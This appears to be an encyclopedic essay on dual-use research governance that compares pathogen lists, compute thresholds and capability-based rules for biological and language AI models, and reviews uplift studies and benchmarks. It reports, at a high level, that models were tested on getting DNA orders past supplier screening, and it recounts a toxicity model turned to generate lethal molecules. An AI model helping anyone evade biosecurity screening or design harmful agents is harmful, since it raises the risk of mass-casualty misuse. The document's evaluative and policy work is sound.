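# Adaptive, pluralistic and capability-based governance of dual-use biotechnology and AI

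## Dual-use research and the lists that govern it

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose knowledge, products or methods someone could also use to cause harm. Much of modern biology fits this description. For example, an experiment that explains how a virus spreads helps vaccine makers, but it might also help someone who wants to spread the virus. Governments, research funders and scientific societies have argued since the 1970s over which of this work needs special oversight and who should provide it. In the 2020s the argument has widened to artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI systems now help biologists plan experiments and design molecules.

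Many reform proposals combine three ideas: that rules should depend on what a tool or experiment makes possible, that they should change as evidence arrives, and that many kinds of people and institutions should share oversight. The system they would change relies largely on lists.

### The basic terms

Lawyers generally apply "dual use" to technology with both civilian and military uses, while life scientists use the term in the broader sense described above. For example, Warmbrod and colleagues (2023), in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, note that the information that lets a doctor find the best dose of a drug for a patient also reveals a lethal dose. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, wrote a formal definition of dual-use research, but Warmbrod and colleagues point out that almost all scientific research could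 fall within it.

So the board defined a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). In the wording that US policy later adopted, this is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield something that could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat", with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A laboratory that studies how a dangerous bacterium resists antibiotics, in the hope of finding better drugs, may be doing DURC even though a health ministry might want that research done.

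Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Engineering a microbe to make a medicine counts, for example, and raises little concern. Only a small part of this research makes pathogens more dangerous, but most public debate is about that part. The field has no agreed definition of "gain-of-function". In *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, a history of US policy, Gillum (2025) reports that many experts now consider the term inaccurate and prefer to speak of research with pandemic risks.

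Biosafety means preventing accidents, for example by banning eating at the laboratory bench. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, such as by locking a freezer and recording who opens it. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) covers both under the heading of "biorisk". The distinction still matters because a measure that serves one may do nothing for the other. An airlock, for instance, keeps a virus in the building but does not stop a trained employee from misusing what they remember.

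### From Asilomar to the select agents

The first large attempt to govern genetic engineering dealt with accidents. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments, and in February 1975 participants at an international meeting at Asilomar, California, discussed whether to end it. According to the regulatory overview *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they included legal experts, physicians and journalists as well as scientists.

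Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead, with four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work required only laboratory coats, a ban on food and drink, and prompt disinfection. The low-risk level added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce aerosols. Moderate-risk work also required gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside it, and host organisms that multiply poorly in the wild. High-risk laboratories needed airlocks, exit showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste. A few kinds of experiment were to be postponed, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

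The organisers had to estimate an experiment's hazard to place it on this scale, and they admitted that they were partly guessing. They sorted experiments mainly by the source of the DNA. DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might carry hidden viruses, needed stricter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals. They called the results "interim assignments" and expected to raise or lower them with experience. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published guidelines on this model in 1976. A 1984 federal manual set out biosafety levels 1 to 4 for laboratories that handle infectious agents.

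None of this covered deliberate misuse, and the omission was intentional. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), whose appendix traces the history, notes that the discussions around Asilomar kept accidental release and intentional misuse apart. Critics have also faulted the meeting as scientists regulating themselves. Misuse became a central concern in the 1990s, after a Japanese cult tried to obtain and release anthrax and an American bought plague bacteria by fraud. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail caused 22 cases of the disease and five deaths.

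Until then, US law had regulated only the transfer of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents". After the attacks, Congress also restricted who could have them. A list suits this job well because an inspector can check whether a laboratory has a listed agent, such as the anthrax bacterium, in its freezer.

### Seven experiments of concern

Knowledge is harder to inspect than stored pathogens. In 2004 the National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It distinguished two dangers: that someone would steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, and that published results or techniques would help someone make a new one. Existing rules dealt with theft, but the committee observed that no national or international body had the authority or responsibility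 to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began.

It proposed such a review for seven classes of experiment with microbes. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects;
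- help an agent escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

This is also a list, but of outcomes. It names organisms only as examples, so a scientist working on an obscure microbe would have to ask the same questions as one working on plague.

Research in any of the seven classes would be discussed, with no presumption that it should stop. Local biosafety committees, about 400 of which had registered with NIH at the time, would review it first and pass difficult cases to a national committee. This would apply to companies as well as universities, whatever the source of funding. The committee that proposed this system rejected defining forbidden research by regulation, because the judgements were qualitative and experts in one field might not recognise what a result meant in another. It expected the seven classes to grow to cover "a significantly wider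 range of potential threats".

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The US government's own, narrower policy came eight years later, after a dispute that began in 2011 over experiments on whether H5N1 bird flu could pass between ferrets by respiratory droplets. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told federal agencies to check the projects they funded or conducted. An agency first had to determine whether a project involved any of 15 named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or foot-and-mouth disease virus. It then had to determine whether the project produced, aimed to produce or seemed reasonably likely to produce any of seven effects. If both were true, the agency assessed whether the project met the definition of DURC.

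Projects that met the criteria needed an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan might change the design of the experiment, add safety measures or specify how the researchers would communicate their results. If such measures were not enough, the agency could ask for redactions, classify the work or withhold funding.

The seven effects in the 2012 policy overlap a great deal with the Fink report's seven classes but are not the same, although the National Academies' 2026 history treats them as such. The policy has no separate entry for weaponisation, though it covers making an agent more stable or easier to disseminate. It also adds making a host population more susceptible and re-creating an extinct agent.

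A larger difference is that the 2012 policy combined the two lists, so an effect counted only if it happened to a listed agent. The Fink classes included making a harmless microbe virulent, but the 2012 policy did not cover this because harmless microbes are not on the agent list. Some hypothetical projects, all federally funded, show how the test sorts research.

| Project | Listed agent? | Listed effect? | Result under the 2012 policy |
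|---|---|---|---|
| Making a listed virus more transmissible | Yes | Yes | Agency judges it against the DURC definition |
| Comparing the genomes of stored Ebola samples | Yes | No | No DURC review |
| Making a coronavirus more transmissible | No | Yes | No DURC review |
| Designing a protein unrelated to any listed agent | No | Depends on the protein | No DURC review |

The test works as intended in the second row, where ordinary work on a dangerous organism avoids an unnecessary review. The third row is the serious failure. None of the 15 agents is a coronavirus, although the SARS outbreak had ended less than a decade earlier, and later US rules on pathogen research had to address the gap. On a guidance page titled *Dual-Use Research*, NIH told researchers it was "very possible" that work on an agent outside the select-agent list would raise dual-use concerns. The policy also would not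 have covered the first project in the table if it had been privately funded.

The policy defines DURC broadly, by what someone could do with the results, and its definition names no organism. It is therefore odd that the policy covers only research involving 15 listed agents and toxins.

A list of 15 agents has practical advantages, since a researcher can check a project against it in a minute and an administrator can count the matches. The policy gave agencies 60 days to report how many of their projects involved a listed agent and how many of those also involved a listed effect. To produce a comparable count of "worrying projects", they would have had to read every grant in that time. One of the policy's two stated purposes was to collect information for its own replacement, so it would be unfair to treat the list as final.

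### Where AI enters the laboratory

Biological engineers often describe their work as a design-build-test-learn cycle. Suppose a team wants a new protein that glows green, the kind biologists use as a marker inside cells. The team designs a DNA sequence that should encode the protein. It builds the sequence, usually by ordering the DNA from a supplier and putting it into bacteria. It tests whether the bacteria glow, learns from the measurements, and designs a better version.

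Two kinds of AI tool help with different parts of this. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained mainly on text, while biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design molecules. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs and can generate new genome-scale sequences.

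Biological AI models are used mostly at the design step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes ESM3, a model that produced a working green fluorescent protein sharing only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Such models can also help with the learning step, when researchers feed test results back into them to improve the next round of designs.

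Language models help with the whole cycle, though less with any one stage. They find and summarise papers for the designer, draft protocols, suggest why a build has failed, write code to analyse tests, and help interpret the results. They can do more when developers connect them to other software. CRISPR-GPT, one such system for gene editing, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful edits. In another set of experiments, scripts from an OpenAI language model directed a liquid-handling robot that assembled DNA correctly.

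A person or a robot still has to do the physical laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps people more with digital tasks than with physical ones, where hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* agrees that the need for laboratories, trained staff and equipment still hinders misuse, but judges that these barriers are weakening.

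Both kinds of tool are hard to govern with a list of organisms. A language model is not an agent or a toxin, and the same model may help a student with homework and a virologist with a listed virus. Biological models raise a further problem because they can produce molecules that work like natural ones without closely resembling them. Another model, ProGen, designed working versions of a common antibacterial enzyme that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural proteins. Names and close matches to known sequences therefore become poorer guides to what a molecule does. A novel molecule is not necessarily dangerous, though, and Chan and colleagues stress that a harmful organism would need many traits besides an unfamiliar sequence.

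### Late rules and early ignorance

Technology often changes faster than the rules for it, which policy scholars call the pacing problem. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists this among the field's key challenges. For example, researchers published the construction of a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, but the US government did not issue its first guidance on how suppliers should screen DNA orders until 2010, and that guidance was voluntary. AI tools may leave less time to write rules. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, which found that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

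In Gillum's reading, US biosafety and biosecurity policy has mostly reacted to incidents. Asilomar is at least a partial exception, since the scientists there paused before anything had gone wrong.

Faster rule-making would not remove the other difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course fairly easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Warmbrod and colleagues give the example of metallurgy. Nuclear weapons depended on it, but the people who studied metals could hardly have foreseen such weapons.

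Asilomar shows the early half of the dilemma. In 1974 a published letter was enough to halt a line of research, yet the organisers conceded that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help them to. They chose to begin with strict containment, call for the missing research and adjust the rules as results came in. The Fink report later described the resulting guidelines as "remarkably flexible and effective". It is much less clear whether the same approach would work for a tool that thousands of people can download.

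### Three separate claims

Capability-based governance bases rules on what a system, experiment or facility enables someone to do, whatever its name or ingredients. Adaptive governance includes a planned way of gathering evidence and revising the rules. Pluralistic governance takes account of several values and kinds of knowledge, and divides oversight among several bodies and instruments.

Writers often recommend adaptive, pluralistic and capability-based governance together. *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), a summary of a NATO-series book edited by Christopher Cummings, Benjamin Trump and others, describes one chapter as pairing capability-based governance with periodic reassessment. But a capability-based rule need not be adaptive or pluralistic. For example, a legislature could permanently forbid every experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible and leave enforcement to a single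 ministry.

The select-agent list is the reverse case, modestly adaptive but still a list of names. Even in 2004 the law required the health department to review it every two years. If governments, scientists and citizens' groups negotiated for years and agreed to ban work on one named virus permanently, the ban would be pluralistic but neither adaptive nor capability-based. The failures of the 15-agent list therefore support the first claim much more directly than the other two, which need their own arguments.

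## Governing by capability

Under the 15-agent policy, a review could begin only with the name of an organism, whereas a capability-based review would begin with what someone could do with the thing under review. Greenbaum's (2026) editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, describes a proposal to classify automated laboratories by what each could produce if an intruder took control, rather than by what it normally handles. Under this proposal, a plant that makes only food enzymes might need tight security.

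### What a rule can attach to

Governments and their advisers have based rules on at least four things other than capability. The select-agent list covers named organisms and toxins. The 1976 NIH guidelines covered a technique, recombinant DNA. The Fink report's seven classes concern experimental outcomes. More recently, the US government tried a rule for developers who trained an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power.

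Outcome rules are the most similar to capability rules and are easily confused with them. An outcome rule covers a planned experiment and the results scientists expect from it, while a capability rule can also cover a tool that thousands of people might later use for experiments its maker never planned.

The computing rule came from a 2023 executive order on AI, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it could do. One example, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use biological and other weapons. But until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a fuller definition, developers had to report a model to the government if they trained it with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. A neighbouring clause on cyberattacks explicitly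 substituted the amount of computing for a test of capability. Until the Secretary settled the technical conditions, a model above 10²⁶ operations that came from a large enough computing cluster "shall be considered to have potential capabilities" for malicious use (Federal Register, 2023).

A developer can count training operations before a model is finished, which is an advantage, but the count is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared existing models with the lower threshold. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded it by a factor of about six, and more than a dozen models came within a factor of ten of it. The computing power used to train such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon have covered many ordinary models.

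Epoch AI also found that Galactica, a language model trained partly on protein databases, probably escaped the biological rule even though it used more than 10²³ operations, because most of its training data was not biological sequences. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could have trained a model on every known protein sequence, about seven billion, and still stayed below the general threshold. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*).

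### One vaccine model under five rules

Suppose a university laboratory trains a protein model to help design a vaccine against a common respiratory virus that isn't on any official list. The model generates candidate versions of a viral surface protein that keep their shape, so that the immune system can learn to recognise it. Training takes about 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the old threshold for biological models.

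A year later, the team wants a vaccine that still works after the virus mutates. It trains a second model of the same size on different data, and this model can also predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity. The laboratory still has the same purpose and never makes a virus.

| Kind of rule | What an official checks | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agent | Whether the work involves a listed organism | Not covered | Not covered |
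| Technique | Whether the team uses AI to design proteins | Covered | Covered |
| Experimental outcome | Whether the planned work would, for example, make a vaccine ineffective | Not covered | Arguable |
| Computing power | Whether training took more than 10²³ operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability | Whether a user could predict or design dangerous traits | Not covered | Covered |

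Here, "covered" means that someone looks more closely at the work, not that it has to stop. The technique rule covers both models, but it would also cover a company that designs enzymes for washing powder. Reviewers applying an outcome rule could reasonably disagree about the second model, since the team is making a vaccine but will also learn which mutations would defeat one. The computing rule cannot distinguish between two models of the same size, and it would cover the harmless first model if the team retrained it with a few hundred times more computing power.

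Only the capability rule clearly separates the two models. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) make a similar distinction in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, arguing that a model that designs benign binders (proteins that stick to a chosen target) needs different controls from one that reliably predicts traits linked to causing disease. Applying the capability rule takes effort, because somebody has to test the models to fill in the last row of the table.

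### The argument from function

The case for capability rules has two premises. The first is that harm depends on function, since a toxin injures a cell because of what the molecule does there, whether or not a government schedule names it. The second is that people can reach the same function by routes that no list mentions. If both are true, a list of names will miss some dangerous things, and it will miss more as the routes multiply.

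Few people dispute the premise about function. Pannu and colleagues trace it to a National Academies panel, co-chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, which urged governments to look at the "intrinsic properties of pathogens and toxins that render them a threat".

AI has strengthened the premise about routes. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay by Sam Weiss Evans in *Issues in Science and Technology*, retells a well-known case. Researchers at a US drug company had spent years building models to predict toxicity so that they could avoid it. For a security conference, they searched for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours they had 40,000 candidates that the models predicted were probably lethal. Some were known chemical weapons, but many were new and so could not have been on any list. The researchers wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them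 before the conference invited them.

The conclusion needs one more step, because officials might keep up if they updated a list every week. In an earlier essay, *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* (2016), Evans argues that officials may learn how harmful a new organism is only after scientists have studied it at length in the open literature, and by then nobody can take the information back. Evans also points out that the US dual-use policy did not cover the synthesis of poliovirus, one of the experiments that had led to the creation of the DURC category.

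This is a good argument against relying on lists alone, but it does not show that capability rules would do better, since a rule about dangerous functions helps only if somebody can recognise the function in time. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists set clear boundaries and work well for controlling access to whole organisms, for instance in law enforcement and export control. They object mainly to using lists where the risks are new, and they warn that a list can make people feel safe enough to stop looking. Greenbaum judges the shift towards capabilities to be real but uneven, with most working rules, from export controls to DNA screening, still written around named items.

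### Capability uplift

Any good biology textbook gives its reader some capability, so a workable rule needs a baseline. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies study that the 2023 order commissioned, provides one with the concept of capability uplift, written as ΔAI, which refers to the biosecurity risk that AI tools uniquely add. In practice, this means comparing what a person can do with the tool to what the same person could do with the best alternative. If a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find, its uplift is close to zero, even if the text looks alarming.

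The committee studied tools trained on biological data, not general chatbots. It found that these tools help most in the early stages of the work, when scientists come up with ideas and design molecules. It considered three harmful uses of increasing difficulty. Existing tools could already design toxins, though the committee expected any resulting threat to stay local. They might be able to model a few specific features related to the severity of the disease a known pathogen causes, but there was too little data for much more. No available tool could design a virus from scratch.

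That last finding soon became outdated. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 preprint on using genome language models to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Designing a bacteriophage is still far from designing a virus that could cause a pandemic, and the committee's other main finding, that physically making a design remains a bottleneck, does not depend on the outdated one.

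Uplift also depends on who is using the tool. The review *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* distinguishes language models, which mainly lower barriers, from biological design tools, which extend what is possible. A novice may gain a great deal from a chatbot even if an expert would learn nothing from it, while the expert may gain more from a design tool that the novice could not operate.

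Uplift is an awkward basis for rules because it is measured against what is already available. Once a model with some dangerous capability is free to download, a second model with the same capability adds almost nothing. A regulator who looked only at uplift would have to allow the second model and any later ones like it. To avoid this, the regulator could fix the baseline, for instance at the tools that existed in a given year, or specify which capabilities matter regardless of who else offers them.

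### Capabilities of concern

Pannu and colleagues name capabilities by starting with 13 experimental outcomes that US policy singled out in 2024 and matching each with things an AI model might do to bring it about. Broadly, the capabilities are predicting or designing changes to how easily a pathogen spreads, how ill it makes its host, which hosts it infects, and whether immunity, drugs and diagnostic tests still work against it. They also include practical help with making or obtaining a dangerous pathogen. At the time of writing, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the examples in their table.

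They propose that developers and governments test models for these capabilities before release, using tests that do not depend on any particular pathogen. They would begin with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a transmissible pathogen, unlike a toxin, can keep spreading beyond the people first exposed. They acknowledge that this reverses the priorities of traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

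The capability-based approach still produces a list, and its entries closely resemble the Fink report's seven classes. Because the entries name functions, the discovery of a new virus does not make the list outdated. Only a new kind of dangerous function would, and those appear less often.

### Layers and workflows

A model is rarely used alone, and its surroundings affect what people can do with it. Luhachack and colleagues describe those surroundings as a "capability stack" of five layers, a term they borrow from computing. The first layer is biological data and records of where it came from. The second is the models trained on that data, such as Evo 2. The third is AI agents, which can plan a task, choose software and carry out several steps by themselves. The fourth is automated building and testing in the laboratory. The fifth is public health, where agencies could use the other four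 layers to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster. They associate this layer, unlike the others, with the danger of too much control.

Their main point is that controls should depend on how the layers connect. An agent that can only draft text may need no more than ordinary guidance on responsible use. The same agent may need formal controls if someone gives it access to DNA ordering and a robotic laboratory, even though the model inside it has not changed. Likewise, the second vaccine model in the example above would raise different concerns on a researcher's own computer than behind a chat window connected to a laboratory for hire. The risk of automation also depends on the task. Luhachack and colleagues contrast a robot that repeatedly adjusts the production of an enzyme, which is low-risk, with open-ended automated work on pathogens.

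They present the stack as a planning aid. It helps a funder or a safety committee ask where a capability sits in it and how close that capability is to physical work, but it does not measure how likely or severe a harm would be. They also do not say who would pay for the continuous testing they call for.

Holko (2026) argues in *Toward relational biosecurity* that a workflow can be unsafe even when every component complies with its own rules. Holko calls this compositional risk. In the paper's central example, a company builds a model that designs new biological sequences and manages the model's risks sensibly. A DNA supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences, which works well for known threats. But a harmful design that resembles no known sequence might pass this check, even though neither firm has broken a rule.

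The logic is sound, since safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but Holko acknowledges that empirical demonstrations of this particular failure are "still emerging". The example can also be read more simply as showing that one component, the screening, is out of date and the supplier should improve it. A better reason for looking at whole workflows is that the model's developer, the company running the agent and the laboratory may each know about only one step, which leaves nobody able to judge the result.

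Holko therefore proposes that organisations record where a design came from and what each model did to it, pass on how uncertain the predictions were, and test the workflow as a whole. These measures would supplement screening, access controls and model testing. Someone would have to be responsible for testing the whole workflow, most obviously whoever assembles it.

### Definite rules or expert judgement

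A practical objection to capability rules is that they would be hard to administer. They need the kind of open-ended test already found in US dual-use policy, which depends on whether a scientist can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will produce, say, a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that such policies rely on people without the necessary expertise to apply vague standards. Two universities could reach opposite decisions on the same proposal. The first principle of their plan for pathogen data is therefore that rules should be easy to apply, leave little room for local discretion and treat like cases alike. Clear rules would also save scientists the time they spend arguing about which rules apply.

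The objection carries extra weight because Jaspreet Pannu and Doni Bloomfield worked on both this paper and the one that proposed the capabilities of concern, so they are hardly hostile to the approach. They do not count how often dual-use committees disagree, and the studies they cite on committees working outside their expertise are about ethics boards for research on people. Still, hundreds of committees are unlikely to all read "reasonably anticipated" in the same way.

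Their own scheme still uses the phrase. It sorts pathogen data into levels and defines each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" certain things. They treat these definitions as a first draft that experts would have to make more precise.

Pannu and colleagues say that without concrete measures, evaluations could become "overly subjective and inconsistent", and they see an advantage in question sets and computational tasks that everyone can run in the same way. These would help, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what score is too high. Greenbaum accepts that judgement is unavoidable and calls capability-based governance "a demand for human judgment under uncertainty". On this view, the system can be only as good as the training of the people who run it, which is a reason to change how universities teach biologists. The National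 Academies likewise say there can be "no unassailably objective formula" for weighing risks and benefits.

Lists also require judgement, but officials chose the 15 agents once, for everyone, and local committees only had to apply the list. The objection is therefore a strong argument against leaving each capability judgement to a local committee, but a much weaker one against using capability as the criterion.

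### Capability and the people who have it

Evans raises a more basic objection, questioning whether a tool or a paper has a capability at all. Evans argues that security policy treats knowledge as separate chunks that a government can release or withhold. In practice, a published method is of limited use to someone who has never been trained in it. Danger comes from a combination of training, money, equipment, intent and tacit knowledge, meaning the skills people learn by working alongside others and seldom write down.

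Evans's main example is the H5N1 dispute. The two papers on bird flu at first alarmed the US advisory board NSABB, but its concern eased after the scientists added more about their safety measures, the purpose of the work and the research around it. Evans concludes that the answer was "to communicate more". The essay also quotes Kathleen Vogel, who studied how intelligence agencies assessed the papers. In her view, one properly trained analyst visiting the laboratories over ten days could have learned a great deal that was not in the manuscripts.

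By 2022 Evans had concluded more broadly that all research is dual-use. Officials focus on work they already know is worrying, so new dangers are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. Evans sees "very limited, though still essential, utility" in lists and wants scientists to think about security throughout a project. That would mean training them to do so, rewarding them for it and including other kinds of experts in grant review.

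Capability uplift already addresses part of this objection, because it compares what a particular person can do with and without a tool. A regulator using the concept must therefore specify whose capability is at stake. Examining the tool is also practical, because a government cannot follow the training and intentions of everyone who might download a model, but it can assess what the model would add to a plausible user's capability. Some of what Evans locates in people may also be moving into software. Luhachack and colleagues warn that AI agents may lower tacit-knowledge barriers by turning a broad goal into a sequence of steps that a user can carry out.

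Evans is right, though, that testing a model at a desk cannot establish that it is dangerous in the world, because a high score shows only that one of the conditions for harm is present. Capability rules for tools therefore need to be combined with rules about who may use them and what work laboratories may do for people they don't know. The claim that all research is dual-use is probably true, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because it gives an official with ten reviewers and ten thousand projects no basis for deciding which to review first.

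### Ordinary research in the net

Broad criteria can catch a lot of harmless work. Drug companies routinely predict toxicity in order to avoid it, and the vaccine laboratory in the example needed to know how a virus might escape immunity. The National Academies observe that experiments and tools that could make a pathogen harder to control can also help develop countermeasures. They add that basic research often advances in small steps, so it is very hard to tell in advance which information needs protection. They therefore urge governments to separate capability from intent, so that a worrying capability does not automatically count against the people who have it.

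Supporters of capability rules mostly respond to objections by proposing narrower rules. Pannu and colleagues want regulators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax" and begin with pandemic risks. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted, and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. A capability rule can also allow work that a list would delay, such as a harmless study of a listed organism.

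These answers are sensible, but the narrowness comes from a separate decision about which harms matter most. Governing by capability is not inherently limited to pandemics. A law covering "any model capable of designing a toxic molecule" would also be a capability rule, and it would create paperwork for much of the pharmaceutical industry. The costs would fall unevenly, since a large company can afford to test its models more easily than a university group can.

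### Lists that follow from capabilities

The most promising answer to the complaint about vagueness is a hybrid in which experts decide which capabilities are dangerous, identify the organisms, data or tools that provide them, and publish these as a definite list. Scientists follow the list, and the experts revise it on a schedule.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose something close to this for new pathogen data. Congress would create an independent board with expertise in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn broad capability levels into specific rules, based for example on viral family, the characteristics an experiment measures and the quantity of data. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an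 independent body. The board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself and revisit the details of the rules regularly.

In such a system, experts do the difficult reasoning once and produce a rule that everyone else can apply. Each virus would be listed for a stated reason, which critics could dispute, and the board could remove the virus if the reason no longer held. This is an improvement on a list that only names 15 agents.

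This approach still depends on the experts knowing which data or tools produce a capability, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own classification as a set of hypotheses. They assume, for example, that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for training dangerous models, and say they would have to revise the scheme if models can learn enough from sequences alone. The published list will also go out of date between revisions, as the old ones did. A clause letting the board call in unlisted projects for review would reduce that risk, but would bring back a little of the vagueness the list was meant to remove.

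The hybrid also needs an institution that lasts long enough to revise the number. The 2023 executive order had the same basic design. It combined a definition based on capability with a provisional number that the Secretary of Commerce could replace as knowledge improved, but it was revoked less than fifteen months after it was issued.

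## How well capability can be measured

Officials who want to replace limits on computing power with tests of capability need tests that work. Researchers have tried several kinds, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble real laboratory work. In the simplest, a model answers written questions. In others, it uses software to complete a task. In the most demanding, people work in a laboratory, half of them with a chatbot, and researchers count who succeeds. A model can do very well on written questions and still make little difference to people in the laboratory, which is roughly what happened with the models of mid-2025.

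### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in 2025, covers troubleshooting, or finding out why an experiment has failed. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,024, so a score of 40% is well above chance.

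Chan and colleagues report that virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%, while the leading model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI or a colleague.

A test like this is easy to repeat with every new model, but a good score shows only that the model can produce the right answer when an expert has framed the question. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. The test material can also be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), which introduces a set of 100 routine tasks, says that benchmarks built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

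### Jobs done with software

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software tools and set them three tasks. The models had to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer one, a routine step in genetic engineering, program a laboratory robot to join such pieces, and get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A program marked the results and gave partial credit. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of programming in Python, and gave them up to five hours for each task.

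| Job | Experts' average score (out of 1) | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Getting past order checks | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models only) |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert, but that median was low on the DNA design task. Five of the twelve experts did at least as well as the weakest model, which scored 0.70. Since the experts averaged only 0.33, the other seven, and therefore the median expert, must have scored close to zero. The comparison also partly measures skill at writing Python, since Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several of the experts' submissions and point out that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand.

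Refusals also leave some models' capabilities unmeasured. Three models refused every attempt at the order-checking job and a fourth refused more than 90%, so only four models have a score. A refusal is a good sign for a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model could do the job. Developers can repeat the test with the safeguards off, but outside researchers need their help to do so.

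A score can be too low for other reasons. The robot that followed an OpenAI model's scripts to assemble DNA succeeded in all three attempts, better than the model had done in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its own work in the simulator, while in the laboratory a human assistant ran each script and passed back the error messages until the script worked.

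### People with and without a model

Neither kind of test involves users, so neither measures uplift directly. Early studies with users were reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe two, an OpenAI study of 100 people and an exercise by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, small enough to be due to chance. The RAND exercise found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were with or without a language model.

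Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They gave 57 biology novices eight sets of on-screen tasks, some with access to several models and some with only the internet. They report that the novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio and overstates the gain. Accuracy still rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which put them slightly ahead of the virologists.

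Some details weaken the result. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written tests, although each answered many questions and alternated between having models and not having them. The advantage also disappeared on one long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper. People with models scored 0.53 and people without them scored 0.58. The task's instructions were missing a section, which makes these scores harder to interpret, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappeared because neither group had to search for the paper. If they are right, much of a chatbot's uplift may come from finding the right document, and the uplift will depend on what other resources a person has.

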